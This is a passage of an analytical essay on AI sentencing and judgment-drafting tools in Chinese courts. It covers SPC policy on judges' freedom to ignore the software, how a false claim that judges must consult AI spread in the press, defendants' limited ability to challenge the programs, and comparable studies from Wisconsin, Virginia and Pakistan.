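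The main weakness is that this safeguard applies to judges, whereas Wu and Lin describe anchoring among prosecutors, whose recommended sentence the judge has usually already read. The court would have to withhold that recommendation until the judge had read the facts and entered his own sentence independently. Prosecutors would also need to read the facts and enter their own sentence before opening the calculator.

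A busy judge could also defeat the purpose of deciding first by entering the prosecutor's recommended sentence as his own initial view, and he would have more reason to if he expected a deviation warning later. Deciding first can reduce anchoring, but it does little for a judge who is worried about his performance record.

There is also a conflict with Liu and Li's hypothesis. In the Shenzhen pattern the judge already decides first, and they suspect this arrangement reinforces his initial beliefs. Once he has written down a sentence of 20 months, that number may become an anchor too, and a model that drafts only supporting reasons gives him nothing to disagree with.

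The information a judge sees after his first decision therefore matters as much as the order. A court could show him an independent prediction, or have the language model make the strongest case for a different sentence before it drafts any reasons. Researchers could compare these options with the present system by hiding a mistake in each test file and counting how many judges find it.

The additional step would be most useful in contested cases and for offences with wide sentencing ranges. In a robbery case, for example, the judge's estimate and the program's could differ by years, and finding out why would be worth a few extra minutes. The step would matter less for dangerous driving, which has a low maximum sentence.

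## Must judges follow the software, and can a defendant challenge it?

Having judges decide first only makes sense if they are free to disagree with the program afterwards. A policy that the SPC issued in December 2022 lets them decline the software's help. In July 2022, news outlets outside mainland China had reported that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. The claim spread widely, but the article it was based on contains no such rule.

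### How the claim spread

The Decoder, a technology news site, credited the South China Morning Post. ADN America's *China using AI to 'improve' courts, flag 'perceived human errors'* (2022) cited the Daily Mail and added that judges must consult the AI "by law". Curtis Karnow, a retired judge, repeated the claim in the Daily Journal, an American legal newspaper, where readers had more reason to trust it.

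Chen's Post story, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reported on an article by Xu Jianfeng, director of the SPC's information centre, in Strategic Study of CAE, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) explains how engineers connected tens of thousands of separate court information systems. According to the paper, judges in every court can reach these systems from their desktops, and the software "can provide" help through nearly the whole of a case by indexing files, suggesting laws and similar cases, helping to draft documents and correcting errors in them.

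They never write that a judge must use any of these systems or explain a decision not to. They also remark that getting people to use an information system is harder than building one. A national duty to consult AI would also have been difficult to carry out, because there was no single national system. Budget rules required the SPC and the local courts to spend their money separately, so each court built and ran its own systems.

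Two figures also changed between the journal and the newspaper. Xu and colleagues say that the systems can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%. In the Post this became a cut of over a third in a judge's average workload. They also put the saving in public travel at 200,000 person-years from 2019 to 2021, which the Post gave as 1.7 billion working hours. The two match only if a person works day and night all year:

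200,000 × 24 × 365 ≈ 1.75 billion hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, the saving would be 400 million hours. Both changes made the software look more powerful than the engineers had claimed, and the engineers already had an interest in praising it.

The claim may have seemed plausible because some narrower duties exist. Judges must search for similar cases in certain situations, and Luo found that in some courts they must justify a deviation to their leaders. Courts were also under pressure to adopt the technology. From 2017 the SPC scored them on how well they had built their smart courts, and the national average rose from 72 in 2017 to 88 in 2020. Scoring gives court presidents a reason to encourage judges to use the software, even though the law does not require them to.

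### Free to refuse, but at what cost?

Researchers who study the tools say judges are legally free to ignore them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice says that judges and prosecutors who use Little Judge Bao are both legally free to ignore it. Zheng Xi (2025), a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, writes in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* that many lower-court judges complained to him about crude and awkward systems, and that some were unwilling to use them or refused outright.

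How much effort a judge needs to disagree with the software depends on its design. Guo and Yang compare systems in Shanghai and Suzhou. Shanghai's 206 system gives the judge a reference sentence and leaves him to decide. In clear and simple cases, the Suzhou software extracts the facts, applies the legal rules and produces a judgment that the judge only has to confirm. He can still change it, but unlike a judge in Shanghai, he has to act to avoid the program's answer rather than to adopt it. Guo and Yang think the Suzhou design is more efficient but partly undermines the judge's autonomy.

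Zheng Xi agrees that courts don't require judges to follow the software, but he thinks its scientific appearance puts heavy pressure on judges who want to rule differently. He says they have to reconsider repeatedly and may give in. This pressure is a more realistic worry than the supposed duty to consult AI, although he doesn't report how often judges give in.

### The SPC's opinions of December 2022

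The main national policy on the courts' own use of AI is the SPC's *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which took effect on 8 December 2022. Article 5 contains the principles that officials quote most often:

- AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances.
- Its output is only for reference, both in deciding cases and in supervising judges.
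- The person who makes the decision bears the responsibility for it.
- Users may choose not to use the software and may stop using it at any time.

Courts must keep AI products free of discrimination under Article 4 and must not let faults in a model or its data make a trial less fair. Article 6 requires that the "relevant authoritative entities" be able to examine, evaluate and register the systems, covering how they collect data and the logic by which they assist decisions. Courts must also explain each system's abilities and limits in plain terms when people use it.

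These principles specify who signs the judgment but leave almost everything before that vague. A judge has used the program "for reference" whether he adopts its suggested 30 months after a minute's thought or studies the file for a day and reaches 30 months himself.

The right to decline is also limited because it belongs to the software's user, who may be the prosecutor. The defendant cannot ask the prosecutor to switch the calculator off. A judge can decline to use the program, but that does not remove its number from the prosecutor's recommendation. The opinions are addressed to the courts, so they do not govern the procuratorates, where many recommended sentences start.

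The SPC promises judges that they can ignore the software, but Article 10 encourages courts to develop warnings that flag decisions that deviate from the software's prediction. Even if a warning is "only for reference", the judge may still have to spend hours explaining the decision.

The opinions have limited force. Their number, 法发〔2022〕33号, marks them as a policy document. The SPC numbers its judicial interpretations in a different series, 法释, and those bind lower courts and can be cited in rulings. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes the opinions as guidance that courts cannot enforce as a regulation and that sets no consequences for a breach. A judge who misused AI would face the general rules of the Judges Law, under which disciplinary committees decide whether a judge deliberately broke the law in handling a case or caused serious consequences by a gross error.

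The most important omission in the opinions is that they do not settle whether a court must tell the parties it used AI. Under Article 6, experts appointed by the authorities may inspect a program, but a defendant whose sentence it helped calculate may never learn that it exists.

### Are there newer rules?

The SPC issued another set of AI opinions on 7 September 2026, which is easily confused with the earlier one. According to the SPC's announcement, the new set's 24 articles concern disputes about AI that come before the courts, including liability for self-driving car accidents, the use of personal information to train models, and intellectual property. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) also lists price discrimination by algorithm and false statements by chatbots. A judge would use these rules to decide, for example, whether a company must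 pay for a cloned voice, but they do not govern the software judges use to write judgments.

The SPC is drafting rules for that software. It reported on 20 November, in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), that its president, Zhang Jun, had chaired two meetings to discuss a draft of new opinions on AI-assisted adjudication. The aim is to fill gaps in the rules while trials of the national system continue, as Legal Daily also reported. The participants agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them, and that courts must never sacrifice quality for efficiency.

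Officials from central ministries and other state bodies made more specific suggestions. One wanted ethical tests before a system goes into use, monitoring while it runs and an assessment afterwards. Another asked for a separate chapter of red lines and prohibited uses. A third wanted the draft to distinguish generative AI from "big data" AI and to state which it regulates. This last suggestion could matter most for sentencing. Calculators that average past sentences are not generative, so they would remain under the looser 2022 opinions if the final rules covered only language models.

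The SPC quoted suggestions from these officials and from the legislators, scholars and lawyers at the meetings, but none of the quoted suggestions was to tell defendants when a court has used AI. The final text may still require this.

### Responsibility as a reason to check and a reason to follow

In his work report to the legislature in March 2026, Zhang Jun repeated that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Officials present this as the main safeguard against automated justice, reasoning that a judge who has to answer for the result will not leave it to a machine.

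On paper, judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life, under the SPC opinions on judicial responsibility that 第一财经 cites. A judge who accepts a faulty summary could face questions about it ten years later, and so has good reason to check the file for whether the defendant surrendered.

But a judge who fears blame may also decide that the program's answer is the safest one. In an invented example, he prefers 20 months, the program predicts 30, and he is 70% sure that he is right. If he follows the program and the sentence proves wrong, there is a 5% chance that anyone blames him. If he departs from it and proves wrong, the chance is 20%, because the departure has already attracted attention. His risk of blame is:

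Following the program: 0.70 × 5% = 3.5%

Following his own view: 0.30 × 20% = 6%

With these odds, a judge who cares only about his record will give 30 months instead of the 20 he thinks is right if wrongly departing from the software's recommendation is more than about 2.3 times as likely to bring blame as wrongly following it. If his superiors treated both mistakes alike, he would be safer giving 20 months.

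Personal responsibility should make judges check facts and legal limits more carefully than the length of the sentence. If the program misses a defendant's surrender or recommends a sentence below the statutory minimum, an appeal court can see the mistake, so the judge has a reason to look for it. If the program recommends 30 months where 24 would have been fairer, and the law allows both, there may be no visible error. A judge who chose 30 is also unlikely to have committed the deliberate breach or gross error that discipline requires.

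Zheng Xi expects that judges who follow the software to escape pressure will get less practice at forming their own views, and so will come to depend on it more. He also thinks this weakens the case for holding them responsible, because judges can fairly answer for a decision only if they made it. If the software in effect determines the decision, the judge, the court and the company can each blame one of the others.

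His remedy is to train judges to recognise anchoring and to give them a more relaxed environment in which to disagree. The judge in the example needs the relaxed environment more than the training, because he already knows the program is probably wrong.

第一财经 reports similar doubts among some court staff, who worry that software that drafts judgments or suggests how to decide cases will go beyond assistance and affect the court's independent decisions.

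### Do technology companies take part in judging?

Zheng Xi mainly argues that the companies behind the software have become participants in the trial. Courts turned to these companies because they had too many cases. In 2023 courts received 45.57 million cases of all kinds, 15.6% more than the year before, and they could not hire judges at that rate. The companies took on the work to make money. iFlytek, for example, took in 728 million yuan from its legal and public security business in 2023.

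Officially these companies develop products, maintain systems and run platforms. Zheng Xi says they also do three things that belong more closely to the work of a court:

1. They process its data. Beijing's Huayu has built more than 5,000 high-tech courtrooms and handles over 20,000 hours of trial recordings a day.
2. They control procedure. Software allocates cases and tracks deadlines, and a court in Hefei set up a centre with iFlytek that handles the service of documents, scheduling and transcription.
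3. They take part in the decision. Tools that select similar cases, review evidence or assess social danger affect what the judge comes to believe.

A criminal trial is supposed to have the prosecution and defence facing each other before a neutral judge. In Zheng Xi's account, the software company becomes a hidden fourth party, influencing the outcome through a product whose data and algorithm are secret. The accused has a right to question the evidence against him, but he cannot examine the data or algorithm and has no one to answer his questions about them.

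A defence lawyer can read a legal textbook and argue that it is wrong. This distinguishes the software developer from the textbook's writer, who also influences judges but whom nobody calls a participant in the trial. A developer may also settle questions that the law leaves open. In Peng's theft example, the choice of counting method changed the sentence by two months, and that choice looks much more like a judicial decision than a technical one.

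Even so, calling the company a "participant" can make it sound more independent than it is. Judges and other officials helped design both the 206 system and Shenzhen's model. Where officials chose the rules, the public has as much reason to question the officials as the company. Zheng Xi also warns that machine judging has already caused serious injustice, but the source he cites is an American investigation of COMPAS. He gives no Chinese case in which a company's design changed a sentence.

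He proposes "limited participation" by companies, which would supply and repair the technology. Judges with a technical problem would go through the court's own equipment department instead of contacting the company's staff. Companies would have no role in deciding certain questions, such as whether a defendant is guilty. His examples don't include sentencing, which is strange because calculators already recommend prison terms, while Chinese courts use no comparable program to decide guilt.

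### What the defence can see, test and appeal

As of August 2025, China had no national regulation that expressly governed AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Guo and Yang propose that the accused should have the right to know when officials use AI, to decide whether they may use it, to see its data and algorithms, to demand an explanation and to get expert help. Few of these rights exist in any reliable form today. Wu and Lin found that lawyers in Shanghai often do not know that the prosecutor has used the 206 system.

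The rules on evidence give defendants limited help in challenging the software. They require evidence to be authentic, relevant and lawfully obtained, and would apply if the prosecution put an AI analysis before the court. But a sentence recommended by the software is not evidence of anything the defendant did, and the prosecutor can adopt it as his own recommendation without putting the software's output in the file.

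Companies understandably want to keep their programs secret from competitors, and the SPC supports them. In Article 19 of its 2022 opinions, it encourages patents and software copyright for judicial AI and promises "sufficient protection". Unlike copyright, a patent at least requires the company to publish how its invention works. But much of the information a defence lawyer needs is not a company secret.

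| What the lawyer could ask for | What it could show | Does it expose the company's secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an official used a program | That there is something to check | No |
| The facts entered and the result | A missing surrender or a wrong amount | No |
| The result after changing one fact | How much that fact counts | Slightly, if lawyers can run many tests |
| The weights and code | Double counting or a mistaken rule | Yes |
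| The training cases | Old, unusual or unrepresentative sentences | Partly, and they may contain other people's personal data |

The measures in the first two rows would solve the most common problems with very little effort. If the prosecutor had to attach a printout of the facts he entered, a lawyer could spot in a minute, without understanding the algorithm, that the program had recorded a confession instead of a surrender. Guo and Yang doubt that disclosing source code would explain a complicated system, so the defence might gain more from being allowed to change one fact and run the program again.

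For the real secrets, Zheng Xi suggests a compromise. The company would disclose its technology only when the technology seriously affects the fairness of a trial or a person's core rights, and the court, the company and that person would sign a confidentiality agreement. Prison sentences should easily meet this test. But a lawyer who found that a program always miscalculates a certain discount could not warn other defendants. An exception for reporting errors to the SPC would fix this if the SPC then had to tell the courts concerned.

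Zheng Xi also points to existing complaint procedures, such as Article 49 of the Criminal Procedure Law. Lawyers can use it when officials obstruct their work, but they have to know that a program was involved. The complaint goes to the procuratorate, which may be the office that used the program.

An appeal is the more practical route, because the defendant can challenge the sentence without knowing how the judge arrived at it. It works best against a visible error. If the judge overlooked the defendant's surrender, for example, counsel can point to the case file and the sentencing guidelines. An appeal is weaker when the judge acknowledges the surrender but takes only 10% off a base sentence of 60 months, leaving 54. The guidelines allow a reduction of up to 40%, to 36 months, so both sentences are lawful. Counsel can ask for a larger reduction, but cannot argue that the judge simply copied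 the weight a program gave the surrender if nobody has disclosed that a program was used.

One Chinese court has shown that detailed disclosure of AI use is possible. In a 2025 civil case, the Xiamen Maritime Court suspected that a lawyer had used AI to prepare a submission, and ruled that users must disclose AI use that could affect the substance of a case. Its trial guidelines from that September reportedly require litigants to identify the AI-generated passages, the tool and its settings, the data and prompts they entered, and how they checked the result. A defence lawyer would want almost the same information from a prosecutor who had used a sentencing calculator. However, the guidelines apply only to people who appear before this one maritime court, and impose nothing on judges or prosecutors.

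Even without disclosure, the defence can run its own calculation with Little Judge Bao, which is open to anyone. Lawyers can also enter a description of the facts into Fa Xiaotao to see how similar cases ended, how many each court handled and what the judgments contained. Win-or-lose statistics are of little use when conviction is almost certain, but the past judgments may help counsel argue for a shorter term.

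Before a client signs the plea statement, a defense lawyer can enter the agreed facts into a public sentencing calculator and change them one at a time to see which affects the result most. If it is compensation, the lawyer knows to ask whether the prosecutor counted it and whether the client's family can still pay. The lawyer can't tell from the calculator what the prosecutor saw, because the prosecutor may have used a different program, a newer version or other settings.

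## Do studies from other countries point the same way?

Researchers have not isolated the software's effect on sentences in China, but they have had better data in the United States, where some courts adopted risk scores on a known date and one county showed the scores to a judge in randomly chosen cases. Studies using these data mostly find that judges often go against the scores. This finding offers little reassurance about China, because judges there mostly do not receive the same kind of advice under the same conditions.

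### Useful predictions, modest effects

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk tools for pretrial release, sentencing and parole. They separate three questions:

1. How well does the tool predict events such as a new arrest or a missed court date?
2. Does it predict them better than a judge working alone?
3. What changes when a judge who keeps the final decision receives its advice?

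A tool can predict well without beating the judge, and it can beat the judge but change nothing because he ignores it.

Researchers usually answer the first question with a measure called AUC, the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. At 0.70, the tool ranks such a pair wrongly three times in ten. Earlier reviews found values of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of sentencing tools.

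The evidence on the second question is mixed. In a simulation of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges had given too much weight to the current charge. They released high-risk people who faced minor charges and treated low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. Zhou reached a similar conclusion about Chinese arrest decisions, though his conclusion depended on how he sorted the factors.

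In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have so far had a modest influence at best on bail decisions and sentences. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found less incarceration where courts used risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States. The review also leaves out software that retrieves cases or drafts documents, so it is more relevant to China's social danger assessments than to the other tools in its courts.

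### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest study comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money (cash bail) to be released or can leave on a promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The researchers calculated the assessment's recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

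| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the tool's advice (right-hand column), he agreed with it three times out of four. He agreed almost as often when he had not seen it, so the advice accounts for only 5.6 percentage points of that agreement. The near-97% adoption rate for Chinese prosecutors' recommendations needs the same correction, but nobody knows how often Chinese judges would have chosen the same sentence without a recommendation.

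The trial also tested whether the advice made decisions more accurate. That is normally hard to measure, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment gets round the problem. The number of wrong decisions in each group is:

errors = released and offended + would not offend if released − released and did not offend

Here "released" means released without cash bail. The middle term is unknown, but it should be about the same in two randomly chosen groups of equal size, so subtracting one group's errors from the other's cancels it out.

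Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates. Following the tool in every case would generally have given worse results than letting the judge decide, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results. A Chinese procuratorate could run the same kind of trial on its danger score if it tracked the suspects it released.

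### Jailed despite a low score

Virginia has used a risk score in sentencing people for drug, fraud and larceny felonies since 2002. If the score is below a cutoff, the judge's worksheet recommends an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues studied more than 50,000 of these convictions, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). The recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

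When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration and the judge agreed, about 14% of offenders reoffended. When the judge chose incarceration despite that recommendation, 25.71% did. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

The gap does not by itself show that the judges were wrong. For example, 400 of 1,000 low-scoring offenders might have an untreated addiction that the judge can see but the score does not include. Whatever the sentence, 25.7% of those 400 would reoffend, as would 14% of the other 600. If the judge jailed exactly those 400, the reoffending rates would match Virginia's, even though jail made nobody more likely to reoffend and the judge correctly identified the riskier group.

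Jail could also have caused the extra offences, for instance by making people lose their jobs. Stevenson and Doleac (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019) tested this by comparing offenders just below and just above the cutoff. The two groups were nearly alike, but those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing, so the judges' selection of riskier people more likely explains Ho's gap.

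Some judges may have had reasons unrelated to risk, such as the seriousness of the crime. Others may have had nowhere else to send the offender. *Judging Risk*, a study of the same tool, found that only 42% of offenders rated low-risk received an alternative sentence, and a strong majority of the judges surveyed said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison.

Stevenson and Doleac are less positive about the tool than Ho. They found that low scores led to shorter sentences but high scores led to longer ones, so total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. They also found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. They reached the same overall conclusion in the published version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac 2024). Ho's results for low-risk offenders can still be right, because those results do not count the people whose sentences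 got longer.

Both teams looked at race, which the score does not include. Ho found that judges generally gave similar sentences to Black and white defendants with the same score, except when the tool recommended an alternative. Judges then rejected the alternative more often for Black defendants, who served about a month longer on average than comparable white defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes similar behavior by Kentucky judges using a pretrial tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparity across Virginia as a whole, but did find one in the courts where the score had the most influence.

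Chinese courts could have the same problem with household registration. Even if a calculator treated rural and urban defendants identically, a judge might accept its lenient recommendations for one group and override them for the other, which testing the calculator alone would not reveal.

### A language model for judges in Pakistan

Shenzhen's court has not published a comparison between judges who use its language model and similar judges who don't, but researchers have made such a comparison in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

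Judges who had the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who had only the general course. They asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, which carry a greater risk of invented answers, and more often had it improve or summarise text. A district with the median share of judges in the fully trained group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judgments showed no decline.

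The 6.3% gain in the Pakistani trial is far smaller than the 50% rise in cases per judge that Shenzhen reported, although the two figures measure different things. Only some judges in a district had both the assistant and the training, so the effect per trained judge was probably larger. Even so, the trial suggests that much of Shenzhen's increase came from something other than the model. The trial did not measure whether the assistant changed prison terms.

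### Do language models follow the law more closely than judges?

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o the same war crimes appeal that researchers had given to judges in Zhejiang. They compared its answers with those of 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. The experiment varied whether the precedent supported the conviction. It also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should have made no legal difference.

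When the precedent supported conviction, all the judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, but only 40% upheld that of the sympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 96% and 100% of its runs for the two defendants. The students also followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The percentages for the judges are rough because about eight judges decided each version of the case.

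None of the American judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The Zhejiang judges likewise seldom mentioned the precedent that had influenced them, so influences are hard to find by reading judgments in both countries. A strongly favourable precedent made the Chinese judges much more likely to overturn the conviction, while the Americans did not follow precedent to a statistically significant degree. Both samples are too small to establish a national difference, but the results are a reason not to assume that Chinese judges would resist advice as often as American ones.

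*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up study, used GPT-5 and a different case. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the sympathetic party, though the judges again paid little attention to the law. The study counts any departure from the law as an error. By that standard, the court that sentenced Zhao Chunhua to three and a half years for the guns at her balloon stall made no error. Following the law closely also does little to determine a prison term when the law allows anything from three to ten years.

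*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper presents this as a sign that the models are more accurate, on the grounds that their sentences must then be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

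A model can stay closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves do and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 9 years differs from it by only one. But if the right sentence is 6 years, the judges miss it by an average of 2.8 years and the model by 3. Consistency around the usual sentence is therefore little evidence that the sentence is just, which is also Wang Yijue's objection to Chinese sentencing software. Two cases also would not show how well a model handles the variety of ordinary cases, and the models that Hu and colleagues tested on real Chinese judgments did badly.

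### Why courts choose different tools

Lim and Akdemir, who teach law in Singapore, point out something odd in how common-law courts, where earlier judgments are a source of law, respond to AI. In the Loomis case, an American court accepted a secret risk score that could affect how long a man spent in prison. Yet judges in the United States and Britain have reacted with alarm when lawyers cited cases that a language model had invented. Chinese courts, meanwhile, use AI in judging itself, mainly to make decisions more uniform.

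Their explanation is partly practical. Chinese courts have enormous caseloads and, in poorer regions, too few well-trained judges, so software can substitute for the training that judges elsewhere share. The explanation also concerns power. Common-law judges draw authority from their discretion and their control over what past cases mean. A program that standardises reasoning threatens both, while a risk score leaves that authority largely intact. The Chinese Communist Party sees judges' discretion as a threat to its own authority, so it welcomes tools that limit that discretion.

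The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The angry language in those rulings is weak evidence that judges resist AI, because a judge can object to a lawyer who cites nonexistent cases without objecting to AI in judging. Some Chinese judges have also told Zheng Xi that they refuse to use it. Pakistan, which is also a common-law country, has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and a backlog of 2.26 million cases, and its judiciary helped build a language model for its judges. This suggests that workload may matter more than legal tradition.

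### Why the American results may not carry over

In Virginia, as in China, machine advice reaches plea negotiations before it reaches the judge. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the worksheet, and around 88% of felony convictions in the period studied came from guilty pleas. But the Virginia judge then receives the worksheet and can see that the recommendation comes from a risk score, while a Chinese judge may see only the prosecutor's recommended sentence, with no sign that a program suggested it.

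That difference could give the advice more influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an old American study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who would discount a number from a machine may accept the same number from a prosecutor. The Wisconsin trial does not rule this out, because the judge there knew where the advice came from.

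Virginia has also gone further than China in regulating AI tools at the prosecution stage. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a human to make every decision on prosecution as well as sentencing, whereas the SPC's 2022 opinions cover only the courts. The Virginia law also leaves the tool's recommendation open to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", though it does not itself require anyone to tell the defendant about the tool.

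Virginia also supervises its judges, though to a different degree than China does. Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and since 2009 the legislature has formally considered their compliance when deciding whether to reappoint them. But a low risk score only adds the alternative sentence to the permitted options, so a judge who sends a low-risk offender to jail within the usual range is still following the guidelines and does not have to explain the sentence.

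Stevenson and Doleac expect risk scores to be a poor way of changing sentences unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommendation. A deviation warning that reaches a judge's superiors could be such a penalty. By their reasoning, advice of the same quality should influence judges more in a Chinese court with these warnings than it did in Virginia.

Judges outside China may also use a program to protect themselves from blame. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences fell after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from criticism if the offender committed another crime. Lim and Akdemir similarly argue that judges in China who follow officially approved software can direct complaints at the system. If this explanation is right, using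 a tool to avoid blame made some sentences shorter in Virginia, but in China it would push judges towards the usual sentence, whether that is longer or shorter than the one they prefer.

The programs differ most in what they predict. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to get high risk scores in Virginia. Judges there often gave them lenient sentences anyway, because they considered young people less to blame. A judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation, because risk is only one factor in sentencing.

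A Chinese program that predicts the usual sentence already includes the discount that courts give for youth, along with whatever else normally affects the term. A judge who disagrees with it has to find a fact that the program left out or argue that the usual sentence is wrong. That argument is hard to make when the judge's superiors want similar cases to get similar sentences.

Predicted sentences are also harder to test, because no later event can show whether a thief should have received 24 or 30 months. Even a perfectly run experiment in China could show how much the software changed sentences, but not whether it made them fairer.
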